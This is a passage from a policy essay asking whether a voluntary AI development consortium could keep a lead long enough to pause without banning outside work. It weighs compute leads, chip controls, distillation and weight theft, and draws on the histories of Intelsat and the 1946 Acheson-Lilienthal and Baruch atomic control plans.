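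Measures that slow the research itself have much larger effects in these forecasts. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. That share is 64 per cent in their example of a company's accounts. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they still consider too short to prevent AI systems from taking control.

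The two-to-three-day figure is a poor guide to what a merger of several leading developers could achieve, because it covers one company postponing one training run. A consortium could slow the research of all its members at once, and it might start with a longer lead. The figure also leaves out the value of what Anthropic does with the time. If better security prevents a theft of the weights, six weeks of security work could be worth far more than a few days' delay. A consortium would gain little time by postponing large training runs if its researchers, human or artificial, carried on at full speed.

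### How outsiders catch up

A lead lasts only as long as outsiders have to do the work themselves, and they have several ways to avoid some or all of it. They can read published results, or hire former consortium staff, who may not bring any weights but will remember which approaches failed. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one, or steal the weights and have the better model itself.

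A consortium that copied CERN's duty to make results generally available would help its rivals from the start. Secrecy would reduce this risk, but Parrack warns that distillation, stolen weights or copied algorithms could let China or another state make up much or all of the American lead overnight. Citing work by the research organisation RAND, Parrack adds that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. A single theft could therefore erase a nine-month lead, although the thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and skilled staff to improve it.

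Copying can also work in the consortium's favour. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose half of a rival's progress comes from copying the consortium. If the consortium halves its speed, the rival slows to three-quarters of its former speed, and a nine-month lead lasts 36 months instead of the 18 it would last if the rival did not slow. The true figure would be lower than 36, because a rival nine months behind still has nine months of existing results to copy.

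This creates a trade-off over security. If the consortium keeps its results secret, rivals progress more slowly at first, but they also learn to work without those results, so a later pause by the consortium doesn't slow them. If it lets results leak, a pause slows everyone, but its lead is small and a single theft may end it. Good security is still the safer choice, since stolen weights could give a dangerous model to someone with no interest in pausing. But with good security, the consortium cannot count on its own caution to slow anyone else.

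### Fewer racers and shared safety research

A defender of partial mergers could accept all this and still argue that fewer racers are better than many. In the race model, merging ten of eleven states considerably reduced the chance of disaster. Two developers can also negotiate more easily than eleven, and each has only one other to watch. A merger might then be useful mainly as preparation for an agreement. Lifland recommends a similar sequence without a merger. The United States would first pause its AI research to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

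If the two remaining developers agreed to slow down together, they would gain more time than the leader's head start allows, but the extra time would come from their agreement about what each may train. Miotti similarly credits the global compute cap with letting MAGIC do research without getting locked into a race. A partial merger without such an agreement can reduce the danger but does not end the race.

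The leader may also have less to fear from slowing down than the size of its lead suggests, because careless rivals can suffer setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. This helps a consortium that moves somewhat more carefully than its rivals, but one that stopped for two years would need those rivals to suffer far larger setbacks.

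Safety research is the clearest case in which a joint project does not need a monopoly. If a consortium finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every developer that adopts it becomes safer, including rivals. The consortium therefore wants rivals to copy its safety methods, even though copying normally erodes a lead. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would work this way. Amodei similarly justifies Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top," by arguing that other companies can adopt its published safety methods and have to match its good practices to attract staff.

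Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A research consortium that did not train frontier models could avoid most of this problem, because it would have no competitive position to defend.

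Sharing safety methods works best when they take little time to use. Developers will readily adopt a test that takes an afternoon, but a company whose closest rival is two months behind is much less likely to adopt a method that adds three months to training, even if the consortium shares it for free.

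## Whether a monopoly can hold without a ban

A consortium might prevent close rivals without a ban by training much larger models than anyone else, paying other states not to compete, hiring most of the people who know how to build frontier models, or taking control of the supply of chips. Forethought's plan for an international project combines all four with limits on outside training, which suggests that these measures may not be enough on their own.

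### Outspending rivals

Forethought proposes that governments fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project is decisively ahead and can go slowly at crucial points. Governments can also remove obstacles that hold companies back, by commissioning power plants and relaxing planning and environmental rules for data centres. If they promise to buy a very large number of chips, Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and its manufacturer TSMC can expand with less risk. All this would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over its development.

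The length of the consortium's lead depends on how fast outsiders' training runs grow. Suppose both sides have equally good algorithms and the consortium always uses *k* times as much computation. An outsider whose training computation grows *g*-fold a year then reaches the consortium's present level after ln *k* / ln *g* years.

| Yearly growth in the rival's training computation | Lead from runs 3 times larger | Lead from runs 10 times larger |
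|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 14 months | 30 months |
| 3.3-fold | 11 months | 23 months |
| 5-fold | 8 months | 17 months |
| 10-fold (5-fold, plus slow algorithmic progress) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 30-fold (5-fold, plus fast algorithmic progress) | 4 months | 8 months |

The computing power used in frontier training runs has recently grown fivefold a year. That can't continue indefinitely, because the world's stock of chips is growing more slowly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last two rows multiply fivefold growth by two and by six, the low and high ends of the range for yearly gains from better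 algorithms.

The last two rows are the most realistic for now and roughly fit the present gap between the United States and China. Parrack reports that the United States has nine times China's computing power, which by the same formula gives it a lead of 8 to 11 months. That is close to the 6 to 12 months that Amodei describes as the usual maximum.

A consortium of the leading American companies would start with that lead over China. Runs ten times larger would add another 8 to 12 months, for a total of 14 months to two years. This might provide Amodei's "extra year or two", but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary. The consortium might lead an American company that stayed outside by only the 8 to 12 months from the larger runs.

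To keep this lead, the consortium would have to outspend its rivals tenfold in every generation of models. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on present trends, and doubts that governments would put that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion. It therefore wants the larger runs to start soon. The $1 trillion figure may be too high. If the computation for a frontier run costs $500 million now, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, and costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2030 will cost about $75 billion. A run ten times larger would still cost $750 billion.

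The consortium's rivals might also drop out without a ban if frontier training keeps getting more expensive. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could, usually because the fixed costs are very high. Frontier training has high fixed costs, and fewer developers can afford each new generation.

So far, however, several American companies have kept paying to develop models, and the expected revenue grows along with the cost as models become more useful. Governments may also pay for a second system because they do not trust the owner of the first. European governments supported Airbus for decades even though Boeing could already supply the world with airliners. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that other democracies could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone. States that fear dependence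 are less likely than profit-seeking investors to be deterred by the economics of a natural monopoly.

### How far behind outsiders are now

For a consortium led by the United States, the most important outsider would probably be China, which is very short of hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public documents that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei, which owns the Chinese site and is China's leading AI chip designer, makes fewer and less powerful chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two shortfalls and find that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing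 power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up.

China trails the United States by much less in models than in hardware. The best models from the two countries are 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as cited by the website *US vs China*. A difference in scores can't be converted directly into a lead in months, and scores can bunch together when a test becomes too easy. But Amodei's estimate also implies that a large advantage in chips has produced a modest lead in models.

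The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A state with no AI developers of its own can therefore start from one of these models if it has the chips to run it. The consortium cannot prevent this by outspending everyone on training, and if it advances faster, copying may let the open models advance faster too.

### Benefits for states in good standing

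A consortium could offer other states benefits for not developing rival AI, instead of trying to stay ahead of them. Forethought's draft treaty offers every non-member in good standing a fraction of the profits, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and the right to buy access to models that the consortium makes generally available. These states could also trade in products developed by AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

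The profit share comes from the 10 per cent of equity that the plan reserves for states in good standing. The plan divides half of this equally among them and half by population. If all of the roughly 184 states outside the founding group qualified, each would get about 0.03 per cent from the equal division. China has about 19 per cent of those states' population, so its total would be about 1 per cent. The United States would hold 52 per cent but, unlike China, would have to invest for its share.

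One per cent might still be worth a great deal, and Forethought argues in its study of Intelsat that such large potential benefits make agreement easier. A country that could never have afforded a frontier model would give up nothing by accepting the offer, and neither would a government that has no wish to build AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and are more interested in putting AI to use. If so, they might agree not to build it in return for fairly little.

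But the offer is most attractive to states that would have abstained anyway. The few that could nearly match the consortium have the most to give up, and money may not compensate them. A government that fears domination by the owners of AGI is worried about relative power, and others would still hold 99 per cent if it accepted a 1 per cent share. Chan's description of Chinese policymakers' aims may also become outdated if an American-led project begins to train models ten times larger than anyone else's.

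Paying non-members not to develop AGI also works only if they trust the consortium to keep paying once it has AGI and no longer needs their restraint. Forethought's proposal would protect the founding members against American defection by dividing the encrypted weights among them and giving their leaders access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Non-members in good standing would have neither safeguard. They could start developing AGI themselves if their share of the profits stopped arriving, but by then they might be too far behind for this to matter.

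The promises would be made to governments, but companies do much of the training. If a company wanted to start a run above the limit without permission, its government would have to stop it to remain in good standing. The consortium would in effect be rewarding other governments for imposing national bans, and would need a way to check that they enforced them. Forethought's plan rewards states that abstain and also shuts those that refuse out of AI-related trade.

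### Hiring the researchers

Frontier training needs people who have done it before, and a consortium could try to employ most of them. Forethought thinks an international project would recruit better than a purely American one. Foreign researchers might be reluctant to help build AGI if doing so would leave the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best Americans might not want to work for a government project. An international project might also make staff more willing to accept burdensome security rules.

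This could slow outsiders for a while, especially those trying to build a team from nothing, but it would do less to slow existing teams. Forethought proposes contracting development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the consortium chose only one, the others would become its most experienced outside rivals. The consortium could offer their staff higher salaries, but those companies could raise pay too, and some people would stay because they disliked the consortium's methods or its owners.

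The need for security also limits whom the consortium can hire. To guard against Chinese espionage, it would probably turn away many researchers with close ties to China, who could then work for Chinese laboratories. Universities and companies keep training new experts, too. And if AI systems come to do most AI research, outsiders with a good model and plenty of chips will need fewer human experts.

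Forethought mentions that other countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on US-based AI projects, as one way to bring the United States into a joint project. A consortium could likewise ask its members to keep their researchers away from outside projects, but that would be a prohibition on helping outside development.

### Controlling the chips

Chips are probably the hardest necessary input for outsiders to replace, so controlling them is the most promising alternative to a ban. Under Forethought's plan, members would get new chips first and might secure a guarantee that the most advanced ones went only to the project. The chipmaker TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, might promise to supply only countries in good standing. Forethought argues that these companies need not lose money if the project's demand grew enough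 to replace the lost sales.

If the consortium relied only on contracts, a rich outsider could outbid it. Each higher bid would make exclusivity more expensive, and the high prices would encourage other manufacturers to enter the market. A government can avoid the bidding by issuing an order. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might do this for a national project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential goods and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that this "may enable a de-facto ban" on outside frontier training, because the project would monopolise the necessary computing power. Whether the government could use the law this way is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

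A government that uses the law to take all the chips has imposed a ban in another form. A company may still be free to train any model, but a supplier that sells it the hardware breaks the law. Officials have to find hidden stocks, decide who may have chips for other purposes, and punish illegal sales. In one respect, taking the chips is broader than banning large training runs, because companies use the same chips to run finished models. A hospital that wanted to run a small medical model might need a chip allocation from the government, although a compute threshold for training would not affect it.

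American export controls are partly responsible for the present gap between American and Chinese hardware. Somala and Bye find that they limit Huawei's most important ways of expanding production and performance. Loosening the controls could shrink the gap quickly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China's present shortage is therefore poor evidence that a consortium could stay ahead by its size alone.

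Smuggling also weakens export controls. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Huang now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. But smuggling may not be enough to close the gap. AI chips need fast, high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply for 2028, its output of computing power would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The memory shortage should ease as Chinese factories expand, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

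Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But they are finding ways to use domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Answering users is less demanding than training, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

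An outsider with too few chips to match the leader can still have enough to train models that an exclusive project would forbid. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describes Huawei clusters of 15,488 chips that reach 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Manufacturers often quote such figures for arithmetic too imprecise for most training, but even at a tenth of that rate, one cluster would pass MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. It would reach 10²⁶ in a little over three months, but would need more than two and a half years to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷.

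Huawei's shortage does help a consortium in one way, because outsiders other than China can't easily turn to Huawei if the consortium's suppliers refuse them. According to the title of Shilov's article, Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China. If Chinese production catches up with that demand, these outsiders will have a second source, and the consortium will lose much of its control over them too.

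### Intelsat's first monopoly

The satellite consortium Intelsat is a historical test of several of these methods. In the early 1960s, the US government wanted a worldwide network of communications satellites owned by a partnership of states. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* lists among its aims "a single global commercial system rather than competing systems". *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) says the United States believed that satellite communications were a natural monopoly. It also worried that separate regional systems would let other powers re-establish their old dominance over communications.

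Fourteen states, including the United States, signed Intelsat's interim arrangements in August 1964. Members invested in the system, earned a return and could use its inventions for free. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the satellites.

European governments wanted the right to launch separate systems if their national interests required it, and the negotiations stalled over this. In the compromise Schwartz describes, the preamble endorsed a single system, the arrangements were to last about five years before the question was reopened, and negotiators gave verbal assurances that members would use only satellites established under Intelsat. Forethought accordingly describes regional systems as disallowed under the interim agreements. But the main agreement, published in Britain as *Agreement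 establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), contains no article that forbids them and lets any member withdraw on three months' notice. Some Europeans later treated the promise of a single system as a mere declaration of intention.

This weak rule held for several years because Europe could not yet build a competing system. Forethought reports that European governments considered threatening to set one up but realised their technology was not good enough. The United States was also the only member with rockets that could launch the satellites, which gave it the kind of power an AI consortium might hope to gain from controlling chips.

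American law protected Intelsat too. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, explain that the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 barred the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, from licensing another international satellite system except to meet unique government needs or where the national interest required one. The FCC also made American telephone companies, chiefly AT&T, activate one satellite circuit for every undersea cable circuit they used. Even when Intelsat was far ahead technically, its position in its largest market depended partly on a law restricting competitors and partly on an order to use its services.

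Technical progress soon weakened the case for a single system. Before 1965, planners thought that a global network might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, with so many ground stations and such complex schedules that every country would have to take part. Then Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, showed that satellites could work from an orbit that keeps them above the same point on the equator. Schwartz notes that three such satellites could cover the world, so a rival system would need much less money and coordination. Better algorithms could likewise make it easier to build a rival AI project.

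### The exclusivity clause

Negotiations on Intelsat's permanent rules ran from 1969 to 1971. The United States proposed that members should not build, join or use satellites other than Intelsat's for international public communications. A group of countries led by France objected to a monopoly. They complained that too few Intelsat contracts went to companies outside the United States, and they feared losing sovereignty over their communications. By then the United States had proposed separate satellites for its own domestic traffic, which made its demand for a single system harder to defend.

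The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which came into force in 1973, kept a single global system as an aim but let members build others after a consultation. Under Article XIV(d), a member that wants separate satellites for international public services must give all relevant information to the Assembly of Parties, where each member state has one vote, and consult it. The consultation is meant to ensure technical compatibility and "to avoid significant economic harm to the global system of INTELSAT". The assembly then has six months to give its findings "in the form of recommendations".

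These recommendations were not binding, though Rein and Frank write that a member had to consider them in good faith before making its own decision. The United States had wanted Intelsat's board to have binding authority over separate systems, but later announced that it would not consider itself bound by a negative finding if it had met its obligations in good faith. Disputes could go to binding arbitration, and the assembly could expel a member that broke the agreement. But Schwartz thought Intelsat was unlikely ever to expel the United States, because doing so would disrupt world communications and destroy Intelsat. An AI consortium that depended on American chips and money would have the same difficulty expelling the United States.

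The clause applied only to international public services. Domestic satellites and specialised services such as weather observation needed no economic review. Satellites used solely for national security were completely exempt. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would leave out military models, which may be the ones rival governments most want to build.

The agreement does not define "significant economic harm". In its 1985 decision on separate systems, reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, the FCC reported that negotiators had chosen "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any". Intelsat had judged each case separately, without a numerical test, so the FCC devised its own. It reasoned that harm would be significant if Intelsat's return on capital fell below what investors could earn without risk. Suppose a safe investment pays 8 per cent and investors normally expect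 12 per cent from a business like Intelsat. A fall in Intelsat's return to 9 per cent would then be harm, but not significant harm. The US government, which wanted to admit competitors, was therefore also deciding how much they could harm Intelsat.

### How competitors arrived

The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's rules could not have stopped Intersputnik, which was outside Intelsat, but it remained small. Forethought points out that most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the Soviet Union had little reason to build a large international network. This was lucky for Intelsat, because the Soviet Union was its main political opponent. Intelsat later allowed Algeria, one of its own members, to use Intersputnik for telephone and television services.

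More serious competition came from other members. By the mid-1980s, Schwartz reports, they had coordinated six separate international systems with Intelsat, including one for Europe, one for the Arab states and one for South-East Asia. An American maritime system went through the process first, in 1974. Intelsat usually found little harm because the traffic would have gone by land or been uneconomical to send through its own satellites. Rein and Frank wrote in 1989 that Intelsat had never disapproved a request under Article XIV(d). Membership was attractive enough to grow from 14 states in 1964 to 109 by the mid-1980s, but members still wanted systems of their own.

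Then the United States stopped supporting a single system. Five companies had applied to offer international satellite services, some of them across the Atlantic, that would compete directly with Intelsat. In November 1984, President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the national interest, and in July 1985 the FCC conditionally authorised them. The companies could sell or lease capacity for private networks and television, but could not connect to the public telephone network. The US government calculated that this restriction would shield 90 per cent of Intelsat's revenue from direct competition.

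Even this partial protection needed elaborate enforcement. The FCC required licensed companies to put the restriction in their contracts with customers and foreign authorities. Users with switchboards had to configure their equipment to block forbidden connections, and a company official had to certify this under oath. The FCC acknowledged that it would have to rely on foreign governments to enforce the rule abroad.

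The United States withdrew other protections later in the decade. It allowed private investors to lay as many fibre-optic cables as they liked on major routes, and in 1988 the FCC stopped allocating traffic between cables and satellites. During the 1990s, cables took over much of the telephone traffic between fixed points. Wear, Intelsat's general counsel, argued in *INTELSAT* (1995) that telecommunications had become a mature, competitive market and no longer needed the patronage of national governments. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. By then, Forethought notes, the end of the Cold War had removed much of America's original motive for supporting it.

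### How far satellites resemble AI

Intelsat's history supports the second premise of the argument for a ban, that size and attractive terms do not reliably keep a consortium ahead. Intelsat's members joined for the benefits but still built competing systems, the technology became easier to copy, and the leading member changed its mind about the value of a monopoly. All three could happen to an AI consortium.

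Forethought credits Intelsat with a near-monopoly of more than a decade. That might be long enough for a voluntary AI consortium, which could then pause for years at a time. But Intelsat started with much better protection from competitors. Its potential rivals could not launch their own satellites, while Chinese AI developers already train models not far behind the best American ones. The United States also controlled access to rockets by itself, but it depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for advanced chips. An AI consortium would therefore need several governments to cooperate before it could exercise similar control.

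Intelsat's history is weak evidence about the dangers of losing a monopoly, because competition between satellite systems was harmless and often useful. It gave customers more services and forced Intelsat to lower its prices. Intelsat's rules against price discrimination extended the lower prices to poorer countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. A second satellite system did not make the first one less safe, but a close rival might force an AI consortium to shorten its tests or abandon a pause.

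This difference also makes Intelsat an uncertain guide to how hard states would try to preserve a monopoly on AI. Intelsat's members approved every request partly because they had little to lose, and an AI consortium's members might be stricter if they thought a rival could cause a catastrophe. But outsiders would also have stronger reasons to compete, since AGI would have far more economic and military value than satellite communications. They might also catch up much faster, because they could steal a copy of the consortium's model, whereas Intelsat's competitors had to build and launch their own satellites.

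## The 1946 plans for international ownership of atomic energy

Atomic energy is a closer parallel to AI than satellites are, because a single rival programme could be catastrophic. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry and that everyone else give them up.

In early 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That January, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. The group's chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and its leading technical adviser was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal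 Report*.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection

The simplest scheme would have let every country develop atomic energy as long as it promised not to make bombs and admitted inspectors. Vannevar Bush, the US government's chief wartime science administrator, had proposed something like this in November 1945, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

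The Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that inspection alone would fail, because peaceful and military programmes need mostly the same plants. A nuclear reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. A separation plant concentrates uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that has the same two uses. Inspectors who found a large reactor would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the plutonium, and keep checking in case they changed their minds.

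*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, lists the consultants' other objections. Inspection would need a very large expert staff, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers checking other people's work. Having so many foreign inspectors would cause friction, in America as much as anywhere else. A government that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

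The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments and give it to an international Atomic Development Authority. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority control the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining and own the refineries. It would also run the separation plants and the large reactors, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. With a licence from the Authority, states and companies could still operate small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually run power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which had something added to make it hard to use in a bomb.

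The consultants had a second reason for putting development and policing in the same organisation. The Oak Ridge separation plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but somebody might invent a smaller process. An agency that only inspected would soon know too little to recognise such a process, while one that also did research, including research on explosives, would probably find out about it first. An agency with both roles could also attract better staff and design its plants so that theft of material would be easy to notice.

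The consultants expected joint development to make enforcement easier and more competent, not to replace it. Most AI proposals make a different case for a joint project.

### The "red light"

The consultants' main argument was that international ownership would make violations easier to recognise. Suppose a country has 50 lawful uranium mines and diverts a little ore from one of them to a secret bomb programme. Inspectors have to audit all 50, and the owners can explain away a discrepancy as an accounting error. If only the Authority may mine uranium, its own staff run the 50 mines, and inspectors need only look for any other mine. When they find one, they do not have to prove what the ore was for. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light", and applied the same reasoning to reactors. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on how easily inspectors could find a forbidden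 training run.

Inspectors have to find a facility and then establish its purpose. The Authority's monopoly would make the second task unnecessary, but a well-hidden reactor would be about as hard to find as before. The consultants argued that a state would need a long chain of large and unusual plants to turn ore into a useful number of bombs, and could not hide them all. They still wanted the Authority's geologists to have a permanent right to resurvey any region. James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, worried that the consultants had played down inspection too much.

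The red light depended on a law against mines outside the Authority, because the Authority's ownership of its own mines would not have created it. If states could lawfully mine uranium too, a new national mine would be a normal business, and inspectors would again have to ask about its purpose. The consultants wrote that a workable system must remove from nations and their citizens "the legal right" to engage in the dangerous activities. Their plan for joint ownership was therefore also a plan for prohibition, as we would expect from the third premise of the argument about AI.

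The prohibition also needed a line between safe and dangerous activities, and the consultants knew that line would move. New discoveries might make a safe activity dangerous, and the Authority would then have to take it back from the states doing it. The consultants asked how the Authority could do this but left the question open. A compute threshold that has to fall as algorithms improve raises the same problem.

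### A warning without a punishment

The consultants said almost nothing about how to respond to a warning that a country was violating the plan. According to Wu, Conant had told them at the start that sanctions were a matter for the UN Security Council, and one of them thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to comment. Privately, they expected a serious violation to lead to war.

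One member of the group imagined how a country might seize a plant. The ruler of "Ruritania" decides to strip the denaturing material from the fuel in a local plant, and sends soldiers to remove the Authority's staff. Even with good scientists, he needs about a year to make a bomb. The other member countries ask what has happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons, attacking the plant first from the air.

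To deter seizures, the consultants also proposed that the Authority spread the plants among countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. If the system collapsed, several powers would begin the arms race from roughly the same position. This precaution suggests that the consultants did not expect the Authority to end national rivalry altogether.

### What Baruch added

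President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought the consultants had designed only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed but answered that no plan could provide absolute security. When Baruch proposed penalties, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed him, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable in 1946. Truman sided with Baruch.

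In the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which he gave to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch called for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five violations:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
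4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

The fifth violation corresponds to developing AI outside an exclusive project. A state could commit it without making a bomb or intending to make one.

Baruch also insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a state that broke its promise not to develop atomic weapons. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. Baruch's demand was a sharp change in American policy. A year earlier, when governments drafted the Charter, the United States had supported the veto because it would not let other countries order American forces into action.

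Baruch's reason was how quickly a state might build a bomb. He estimated that another country might need several years to make one from scratch. But once the basic science was widely known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a state that seized one of the plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. In private he estimated the warning time at three months to a year.

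On these figures, by building plants around the world, the Authority would cut the warning time for a determined violator from years to months. Suppose other governments need two months to agree that a plant has been seized and six more to assemble an army and reach it. With a year's warning they arrive four months early, and with three months' warning they arrive five months late. The consultants could reply that without the Authority there would be national plants and no clear warning at all. But prohibiting all large plants, including the Authority's, would have preserved the longer warning, though it would have meant giving up most of the benefits of atomic power.

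Baruch's plan was less strict than the consultants' in one way. Mining companies and some of his own advisers objected to international ownership of mines, partly because some countries produced uranium as a by-product of other important ores. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium, with a form of control that could vary from deposit to deposit. This made the plan more acceptable to business but made violations less obvious. If a state may run a licensed mine, the mine's existence is not evidence of a violation, and inspectors have to check whether its owners report all their ore.

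### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko (1946), the Soviet delegate, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, states would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The convention did not provide for international ownership. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would ensure that states complied, with both under the Security Council and subject to its veto.

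| | Consultants | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants? | The Authority | The Authority | States |
| Who mines uranium? | The Authority | States or companies in some cases, under the Authority's control | States |
| What may states not do? | Any dangerous activity, whatever its purpose | The same, without a licence | Make, keep or use atomic weapons |
| Who punishes violators? | Not stated | The Security Council, without a veto | National courts; later, the Security Council with a veto |
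| When does America give up its bombs? | In stages, with no date for stopping production | After the controls are working | Within three months |

Gromyko's position on punishment changed over the summer. In July, the press report *Soviet's Proposal* described him as saying that nations would punish violators within their own borders. By the end of the month, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he called this a misinterpretation because the Soviet plan presupposed that the Security Council would impose sanctions if necessary. In February 1947, at the UN Security Council's *106th meeting*, he said that the need to punish violators was "undoubtedly correct" and that he had heard nobody object to it.

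By early 1947 both sides accepted in principle that a ban on atomic weapons needed international sanctions, but they disagreed about who could block those sanctions. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto, which meant the Security Council could never punish a permanent member against its will, and the permanent members included the countries most likely to build a bomb. He argued that abolishing the veto would treat the great powers as the probable violators from the start and make them suspicious of one another. Wu makes clear that Baruch did regard one of them as the probable violator.

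The Soviet Union had other objections that were at least as serious. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the Authority would interfere in the internal life of states, and he considered the proposed inspections incompatible with national sovereignty. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to declared plants but not inspectors permanently stationed in their country. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. A government outside Forethought's American-led consortium could easily raise the same objection to it.

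The order of events was another difficulty. The American plan would begin with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, while the United States continued to make bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium. The United States was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

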